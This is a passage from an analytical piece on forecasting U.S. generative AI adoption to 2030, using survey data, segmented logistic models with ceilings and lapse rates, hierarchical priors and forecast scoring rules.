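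Arnon's historical curves also weaken the argument from speed. They show that adoption at work slowed sharply once 40–50% of workers were using a technology, which is where generative AI is now. AI adoption could therefore be about to slow, if AI is enough like computers for the comparison to be useful. Otherwise, the comparison is also poor evidence for a high ceiling.

Free versions of AI remove a cost barrier that kept many households from buying computers, but they are unlikely to win over many non-users, because few of them mention cost. Among North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI, only 7% did.

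Rapid improvement is a better argument, because it could change the minds of those who see no use for AI. Most Census respondents with no plans to use AI say it does not apply to their business, and WeWork reports that 13% of them say the technology is not mature enough. A plumbing firm has little use for a chatbot that drafts text, but might want an agent that answers the telephone, books visits and sends invoices. Adoption ceilings for hybrid corn also rose as the seed improved.

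But a technology can improve for decades and still not suit most of the firms that might use it. Goldschlag's example is the industrial robot. An American factory installed the first one in 1961, and sixty years later, after enormous technical progress, 12% of manufacturing establishments used robots. AI software should spread much further, because robots were expensive and had to fit each production line.

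### The case for an early plateau

Small firms provide the most direct evidence for a plateau. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, AI use did not change significantly between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with fewer than 20 employees, or in the information and finance sectors, where use is highest. If AI use had stopped growing in both the smallest firms and these sectors, most of the possible growth would be over.

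Later data contradict this for small firms as a group. Nationally, use rose from 19.8% of firms in early May to 24.6% in early October, a gain of 4.8 points. Firms with at least 50 employees make up 5% of all firms. Even if all of them had adopted AI by October, the national figure would have risen by less than 4 points. Firms with fewer than 50 employees must have accounted for part of the increase, and probably for most of it. Some of those firms may have had 20 to 49 employees, so AI use could still be growing slowly among the very smallest.

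AI use also grew again in the leading sectors. In the information sector it was 39.7% in early May and 43.7% in July, although part of that rise may be noise. When a survey finds "no significant change" over five months, it is often just too small to detect the change.

The same caution applies to surveys that show a fall. WeWork found that AI use in Phoenix dropped from 30.1% to 21.5% in the first half of 2026, while in Tampa it rose by 14.9 points to 32.0%. Use fell by 10 points among finance firms with at least 250 employees and rose by 11 among those with 100 to 249. Businesses in neighbouring size groups are unlikely to have moved in opposite directions so quickly, so small samples are a more plausible explanation.

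National series have dipped and recovered as well. The share of work hours that generative AI saves fell from 1.81% to 1.75% in the third quarter of 2025, then rose to 2.16% by the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*. The slowdown in growth that Allen found in the Census series in the spring of 2025 was also temporary. The fall in use at work that Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found is harder to dismiss because their survey is national, but it is weak evidence of a general decline, since two other national surveys of workers showed increases over the same period.

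The reasons non-users give are better evidence for a plateau than any of these slowdowns. WeWork estimates that 67.5% of firms did not use AI in July 2026, down from 71.1% in January. Among firms with no plans to use it, 61.6% say it is not applicable to their business. That share is 63.3% for firms with up to four employees and 42.2% for those with at least 250. Falling prices and encouragement may do little to persuade these firms, and there are enough of them to keep adoption well below 100% for years.

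Their answers are still judgements about the AI they know. Researchers could use Census Bureau data to check how often such judgements last, because the Bureau contacts each firm in its sample four or five times over a year. They could count how many of the firms that answered "not applicable" last winter reported using AI by the autumn. The plateau would look real for small businesses if 2% had, but if 15% had, "not applicable" would be a poor guide to whether a firm will adopt AI later.

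## Building a forecast with groups, holdouts and partial use

A forecaster who wants to include a final adoption level, holdouts, lapsed users and partial use can do so in a spreadsheet. The steps are:

1. Write down the measure, the population and the date.
2. Split the population into a few segments, and only where each has its own data.
3. For each segment, choose a range for the share of people who would ever become users.
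4. Choose a lapse rate, the share of users who stop each year.
5. Fit the speed to past data separately for each ceiling, since a lower ceiling needs a faster curve.
6. If the forecast concerns work, choose a range for the depth of use.
7. Draw one value at random for each input, calculate each segment's use on the target date, and add up the segments weighted by population. Repeat several thousand times.
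8. Report the median and a range, along with figures for some earlier dates so that people can check the forecast before it falls due.

In step 7, the random draws for the segments should be strongly correlated, because if AI turns out less useful than expected, adoption will be lower in cities and villages alike. Drawing each segment independently makes the national range too narrow. With three equal segments, each uncertain by 10 percentage points, the national uncertainty is 10 points if they move together but only about 6 if they are drawn independently.

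For each segment, the calculation is

$$L = C\,\frac{g}{g+\ell}, \qquad r = \frac{A_0}{L-A_0}, \qquad A_T = L\,\frac{r\,e^{gT}}{1+r\,e^{gT}}$$

C is the share who would ever become users, ℓ is the lapse rate, g is the growth rate after subtracting lapses, and L is the resulting ceiling. A₀ is current use and A_T is use after T years. The first formula comes from subtracting lapses from logistic growth, which gives another logistic curve with a lower ceiling and slower growth.

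### The inputs for 2030

The example forecasts the share of Americans aged 15 to 64 who use a generative AI product in the fourth quarter of 2030, as measured by Microsoft. It starts from the county figures published in May 2026, which describe early 2026, so T is 4.75 years. The breadth forecast uses no data after the first quarter of 2026, so second-quarter data can be used to check it.

| Input | Metropolitan | Small-town | Rural | Where it comes from |
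|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in early 2026 | 32.9% | 21.8% | 16.2% | Microsoft's estimates |
| Share of working-age people | 87% | 11% | 2% | Derived from Microsoft's averages |
| Would ever become users (C) | 80% | 64% | 48% | Assumed |
| Users who stop each year (ℓ) | 5% | 5% | 5% | Assumed |
| Growth rate after lapses (g) | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 | Fitted nationally; assumed equal across segments |
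| Ceiling (L) | 70% | 56% | 42% | Calculated from the rows above |
| Assisted work hours per user, as a ratio | 0.195 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Assumed, to match the national total |

Misra and colleagues estimated an average for each of three county types. These averages combine to the national figure of 31.3% only if about 86–87% of working-age people live in metropolitan counties. The split between small-town and rural counties is less certain, but it hardly affects the national result.

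The 80% ceiling for metropolitan areas has some support. In Pew's February 2026 survey, about 20% of all adults said they were not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next year. By Microsoft's measure, the United Arab Emirates reached 70.1% in early 2026, so a 70% ceiling is no higher than what a whole country has reached, although the Emirates' young, urban and largely expatriate workforce is unusual. The lower ceilings for small towns and rural counties are a compromise between assuming that these areas are only late and assuming that their ceilings are as far below the cities' as their current use is.

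The example estimates the speed from two national figures. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put American use at 26.3% in the first half of 2025, and use reached 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026. With a ceiling of 70%, the ratio of current users to users still to come rose from 0.602 to 0.809 over about ten and a half months, a growth rate of 0.34 a year. With a ceiling of 100%, the same data give 0.28. Microsoft has published no earlier figures by county type, so the example has to use the national speed for all three segments.

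The hours ratio combines two surveys that count different people. In the second quarter of 2026, AI assisted 6.3% of work hours, and 33.0% of working-age Americans used it on Microsoft's measure, so the ratio was 0.19. The example assumes a lower ratio outside cities because fewer jobs there involve office work. These ratios reflect today's depth of use, which is about 16% of work hours among people who use AI at work. Depth rose by about one percentage point a year between late 2024 and mid-2026. If that continues, it will be about 20% at the end of 2030, and the ratios will be a quarter higher.

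### Four runs

For the metropolitan segment in the last run below, r is 32.9/37.1, or 0.887. Growth at 0.34 a year over 4.75 years multiplies r by 5.03, to 4.46. Use in 2030 is then 70% × 4.46/5.46, or 57%. The same steps apply to the other segments.

| Run | Metropolitan | Small-town | Rural | National use | Assisted hours, depth 16% | Assisted hours, depth 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single curve, ceiling 100% | – | – | – | 63% | 12.1% | 15.1% |
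| Three segments, all with ceilings of 100% | 65% | 51% | 42% | 63% | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| Lower ceilings outside cities only | 65% | 43% | 32% | 62% | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| Lower ceilings everywhere | 57% | 43% | 32% | 55% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

The runs with 100% ceilings assume no lapses, and the run with lower ceilings only outside the cities keeps the cities at 100%.

Splitting the country into segments barely changes the national forecast, because 87% of working-age people are in a single segment. Treating rural areas as late adopters leaves the total at 63%, and even a permanent rural shortfall lowers it by only about a point. Someone who needs only the national figure could use one curve with a ceiling of 68% and a growth rate of 0.34, which also gives 55%. The segments help with planning for a rural county, where the forecast is 42% if the area adopts late and 32% if its ceiling is lower.

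The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to assist 18% of work hours in 2030. With lower ceilings everywhere, reaching 18% would require a depth of about 27%, well above the recent trend.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the run with lower ceilings everywhere and a depth of 20%. That run gives 55% use and 13.1% of hours. All the ranges are assumptions. The ceiling ranges from 55% to 90%, and the low end is a few points above the nearly 50% that Norway, Ireland and France have already reached.

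| Input changed | Range tried | National use in 2030 | Assisted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings (metropolitan value; others in proportion) | 55% to 90% | 49% to 60% | 11.6% to 14.3% |
| Lapse rate from now on | 10% to 2.5% a year | 48% to 59% | 11.3% to 14.0% |
| Speed | 30% below to 30% above the fitted rate | 49% to 59% | 11.8% to 14.1% |
| Small-town and rural ceilings | in proportion to current use, to equal with cities | 54% to 56% | 13.0% to 13.3% |
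| Depth of use at work | 12% to 32% of users' hours | 55% | 7.9% to 21.0% |

The ceiling, the lapse rate and the speed affect the number of users in 2030 about equally. The ceiling matters most later, since its two extreme values lead to final national levels of 53% and 87%. Depth affects work hours far more than any other input, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Its low value of 12% allows for unsupervised agents, whose work does not count as assisted hours.

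A forecaster can approximate the random draws in step 7 with three values for the ceiling and three for the speed. This example assumes a 50% chance for the middle value of each and 25% for each outer value. The speed range is realistic because, with a 70% ceiling, growth during 2025 implies a speed of 0.24 a year and growth into early 2026 implies 0.47. The table gives national use in 2030 for each combination, with the speed refitted to each ceiling.

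| Metropolitan ceiling | Slow | Fitted speed | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 49% | 51% |
| 70% | 49% | 55% | 59% |
| 90% | 52% | 60% | 67% |

The median is 55%. Removing the lowest and highest results, which each have one chance in sixteen, leaves a range of 49% to 60%. That range is too narrow to publish because it assumes that the logistic curve is the right shape, that Microsoft's measure is accurate, and that nothing unexpected happens to AI itself. In Wagenvoort's backtests, ranges from early data were also too narrow, especially on the upper side. A reasonable forecast is therefore 55%, with a 90% range of about 45% to 70%. The widening is a judgement, and anyone who makes the same forecast should say so.

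### The objection that more parameters make forecasts worse

The segmented model needs twelve inputs, a ceiling, speed, lapse rate and depth for each of three segments, while a single logistic curve needs two. Van den Bulte and Lilien found that more flexible models gave less stable estimates, and Bemmaor and Lee found that their flexible model lost accuracy faster as the horizon lengthened. These findings suggest that the segmented model will do worse than the single curve.

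*An Empirical Comparison of New Product Trial Forecasting Models* (Hardie, Fader and Wisniewski, 1998) compared eight published models and three ways of estimating them on 19 datasets about new packaged consumer goods. Simple models forecast better than ones with more flexible curve shapes. But models that allowed for differences in how readily people buy tended to forecast better than models that treated everyone alike. Segments represent such differences, so the result supports segmentation, though only for cheap goods that people try within months.

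The objection is strongest when the forecaster estimates every parameter from the same short series. No method can work out separate growth rates for rural and metropolitan users from a national total alone. Separate data for each segment avoid that problem, but the example has only one data point for each county type. Its ceilings and lapse rates are assumptions, and its speed comes from the national total. The segmented forecast can therefore show what different assumptions imply, but there is no reason yet to expect it to predict national use better than the single curve.

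Vartanova and colleagues tried to predict changes in technology ownership between 2022 and 2025. Assuming no change gave an average error of 3.23 points, and a model with only each technology's 2022 ownership and age reduced that to 2.56 points. Adding four ratings of each technology, such as usefulness and ease of use, left the error between 2.55 and 2.61, depending on who gave the ratings. A forecaster should add a segment or an input only if it reduces the error on data the model has not seen.

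### Borrowing information between segments and technologies

The standard remedy for having many parameters and few data is a hierarchical prior. The forecaster treats the segments as members of a family whose speeds vary around a common average, and lets the data decide how far each one departs from it. A segment with plenty of data keeps roughly its own estimate, while one with few data moves towards the average:

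$$\hat{g}_s = w\,g_s + (1-w)\,\bar{g}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_s^2}$$

Here g_s is the speed estimated from the segment's own data, ḡ is the average across segments, σ_s is the standard error of the segment's estimate, and τ is how much true speeds typically differ between segments.

Suppose a small rural survey implies a growth rate of 0.10 a year with a standard error of 0.20, the average across segments is 0.34, and segments typically differ from that average by 0.08. The weight on the rural data is 0.0064/(0.0064 + 0.04), or 14%, so the combined estimate is 0.31. With a survey ten times as large, the weight rises to 62% and the estimate falls to 0.19. Microsoft's model uses a similar method for counties with few users.

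The same method can use data from earlier products. Lenk and Rao (1990), in *New Models from Old*, applied it to the Bass model with two layers of priors. The first describes how the Bass parameters vary across past products, and the second describes how unsure the forecaster is about that variation. Before launch, the forecast comes entirely from past products, and it adapts to the new product as sales data arrive. Lenk and Rao deliberately used dissimilar past products, so a forecaster doesn't need a close match to begin. A later paper, *Forecasting the penetration of a new product* (2000), used a much closer match, forecasting the spread of colour television from the history of black-and-white sets.

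The best data to borrow depends on the parameter. Sudhir, Ainslie and Talukdar (2001), in *Investigating New Product Diffusion across Products and Countries*, found that other products in the same country helped more in explaining how many people eventually buy, while the same product's history in other countries helped more in explaining the speed. For American AI use, this suggests basing the prior for the ceiling on American adoption of the internet, smartphones and social media, and the prior for the speed on AI's growth in countries that are further ahead.

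Earlier technologies and countries with higher AI use both have problems as priors for the ceiling. Internet use reached about 95% of American adults and social media about 70%, so the choice of precedent moves the ceiling by 25 points. Countries ahead of the United States on Microsoft's measure also moved unevenly. Use in the Emirates rose from 64.0% in late 2025 to 70.1% in early 2026, and IT之家 reports the same 70.1% for the second quarter. Singapore went from 63.4% to 64.3%. The flat quarter in the Emirates could be the start of a ceiling or noise.

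### Published tests of borrowing

Few studies directly test segmented forecasts against single curves, and the closest ones test whether data from other products improve a forecast. The journal version of *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries* reports that pooling data across products and countries improved predictions substantially, most of all in the first years after a product entered a country. A single series gives the least information about its ceiling in those years.

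*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) forecasts weekly sales of 86 Intel processors. Its method generates many possible sales paths from a processor's characteristics, the histories of similar processors and any early sales. The paper compares this method with the Bass model and with an earlier method that combines curves from past processors. The table shows the average errors on the paper's scale, where lower is better.

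| Method | 1–8 weeks ahead | 9–16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Bass model | 30.8 | 35.1 |
| Combined curves from past processors | 17.2 | 23.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 14.5 | 20.0 |

The simpler borrowing method cut the Bass model's error by 44% at the shorter horizon and 33% at the longer one, and the newer method improved on that. The simpler method's advantage shrank as the horizon grew, and sixteen weeks is very short compared with four years. Each processor also closely resembles the last, with the same maker and mostly the same customers.

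A second study is closer to this topic because it looks at interest in language models on the sharing platform Hugging Face. But it measures "likes" during 24 bursts of attention to 12 models, with a ten-day window for each, so it provides no evidence about how many people will use AI in 2030.

### When AI differs from earlier technologies

A prior from past technologies helps only if AI spreads in a similar way. If older technologies suggest a growth rate of 0.20 a year and AI's own data suggest 0.34, each with a standard error of 0.05, the combined estimate is 0.27. With a 70% ceiling, that would lower the forecast of metropolitan use in 2030 from 57% to 53%. If AI does spread faster because people already have the equipment, the prior has made the forecast worse. The borrowed path in Arnon's forecast seems to have had this problem.

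A forecaster might have only four or five comparable technologies, which is too few to estimate how much technologies differ, and nearly all of them succeeded. Adoption speed may also change as a technology spreads. *Investigating international new product diffusion speed* (2012) allows for this by letting the speed vary over time instead of fixing it for each product.

A forecaster can limit the damage by using a mixture, for example one that gives 70% probability to AI resembling earlier technologies and 30% to a much wider range of speeds and ceilings. If the data fall far outside what the earlier technologies imply, the weight moves quickly to the wider range. The 70% is a guess, but later data can correct it, which makes it safer than a prior that treats the resemblance as certain.

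When early data contain almost no information about the ceiling, the result is close to what the prior assumed. Langrené and colleagues cite work in which Bayesian methods gave accurate estimates for environmentally friendly technologies from scarce early data, but such estimates depend heavily on the prior. It is useful to run the forecast with two different priors and report both results if they differ.

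### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should record a forecast for each year, not only 2030, and score it against simple alternatives. This table adds two benchmarks to the single-curve and segmented forecasts. One assumes no change after early 2026, and the other continues the growth between early 2025 and early 2026 in a straight line.

| Forecast of national use | Early 2027 | Early 2028 | Early 2029 | End of 2030 |
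|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Straight line | 37% | 43% | 48% | 58% |
| Single curve, ceiling 100% | 38% | 44% | 51% | 63% |
| Segments with lower ceilings | 37% | 43% | 48% | 55% |

Microsoft's estimate for the second quarter of 2026, 33.0%, provides a first check on the forecasts. The segmented model and the single curve both give 32.8%, the straight line gives 32.7%, and the no-change forecast gives 31.3%. All three growth forecasts are much closer than no change, but the result doesn't help to choose between them. The share of people in the U.S. using AI rose by 1.7 points that quarter, although the country's rank stayed at 21st and the headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) might suggest no growth.

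Forecasters should report errors separately for each horizon. An average over all dates would mostly reflect the early years, when every reasonable method does well, and could hide a large error in 2030. The segmented forecast also needs a score for each segment, because the national figure could be right while the rural one was off by 10 points.

Ranges need a different test called coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Four checks on one forecast are not independent, because a ceiling that is too low makes all the later predictions too low. Even ten independent, perfectly calibrated 90% ranges would all contain their outcomes only about 35% of the time, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration.

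Coverage alone rewards vagueness, because a range of 0% to 100% always contains the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards forecasts that are both accurate and precise:

$$\text{CRPS} = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|$$

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E means the average. The first term measures how far the forecast is from the outcome, and the second gives credit for the forecast's spread, which offsets some of the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of a single number, the score is the size of the error.

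Suppose a forecast gives equal chances to 45%, 55% and 65%, and the outcome is 60%. The average distance from the outcome is (15 + 5 + 5)/3, or 8.3 points. The average distance between two independent draws from the forecast is 8.9, and half of that is 4.4. The score is the difference, 3.9 points, and lower is better. A forecast of exactly 55% would score 5, and a vaguer forecast with equal chances of 25%, 55% and 85% would score 8.3. If the outcome had been 55%, the single-number forecast would have scored zero and the first forecast 2.2, so a forecaster who is certain of the outcome does better by giving a single number.

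Zhou and colleagues calculate the score from 99 percentiles of the forecast, using a penalty called pinball loss. If the forecast's 90th percentile is 65% and the outcome is 75%, the penalty is 0.9 × 10, or 9 points. If the outcome is 60%, the penalty is 0.1 × 5, or 0.5 points. The average penalty over the percentiles is about half the CRPS as defined above. This makes no difference when comparing methods, but it matters when comparing scores from different papers.

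### What should change the forecast

National totals will be slow to show which ceiling is right. In early 2028, metropolitan use would be about 43% with a ceiling of 55% and about 46% with a ceiling of 90%. That gap is about the size of a typical survey's margin of error. Evidence about non-users and places where adoption is further along should change the estimated ceiling sooner.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
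|---|---|
| Fewer non-users say AI is irrelevant to them, and total non-use is falling too | Raise the ceiling |
| Interviews a year apart find that a tenth or more of those "not at all likely" to use AI now do | Raise the ceiling |
| The same interviews find that almost none do, despite better or cheaper tools | Lower the ceiling and narrow its range |
| Rural use reaches about 26% by early 2028, against 23% in the segmented forecast | Raise the rural ceiling towards the cities' |
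| Rural trust in AI moves closer to urban trust, and rural use grows proportionally faster | Raise the rural ceiling |
| More than 5% of users stop each year and few return | Lower the ceiling |
| Use in the Emirates or Singapore passes 80% | Raise the upper end of the range |
| Companies withdraw free versions or raise prices, and use falls | Lower the ceiling while those conditions last |

As the easiest people to persuade become users, the reasons given by the remaining non-users will change even if none of them changes their mind. A fall in the share of all adults who say AI is irrelevant to them is therefore better evidence that people are changing their minds than a fall in the share of non-users who say it.

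For rural areas, a repeated survey would be better than Microsoft's figures. Microsoft's model uses county type to estimate use in places with few records, so its estimates may change slowly if the smallest counties start to catch up. The gap in trust that Axios reports between urban and rural areas may close because people use AI more, which would make it a poor early signal of adoption.

Before the evidence arrives, the forecaster can write down how likely each observation would be under each ceiling. Suppose a tenth of the people who said "not at all likely" are using AI a year later, and the forecaster had put the chance of this result at 10% if the ceiling is 55%, 20% if it is 70% and 50% if it is 90%. The starting probabilities of the three ceilings were 25%, 50% and 25%. Multiplying each by the chance of the result gives 2.5%, 10% and 12.5%, and dividing by their total of 25% gives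 new probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%.

At the fitted speeds, the average forecast for 2030 rises only from 55% to 57%, but the average final level rises from 69% to 76%. The update is small enough to ignore when buying software licences for 2030, but not when deciding whether to keep an office open in 2045 for people without AI.

A change in how Microsoft or a survey counts users should not move the ceiling. If Microsoft started counting people who only read AI summaries in search results, its figure could jump by 10 points without anyone changing their behaviour. The forecaster should start a new series, restate the old forecast on the new measure if both measures exist for the same date, and keep scoring the original forecast on the original definition for as long as anyone publishes that figure.
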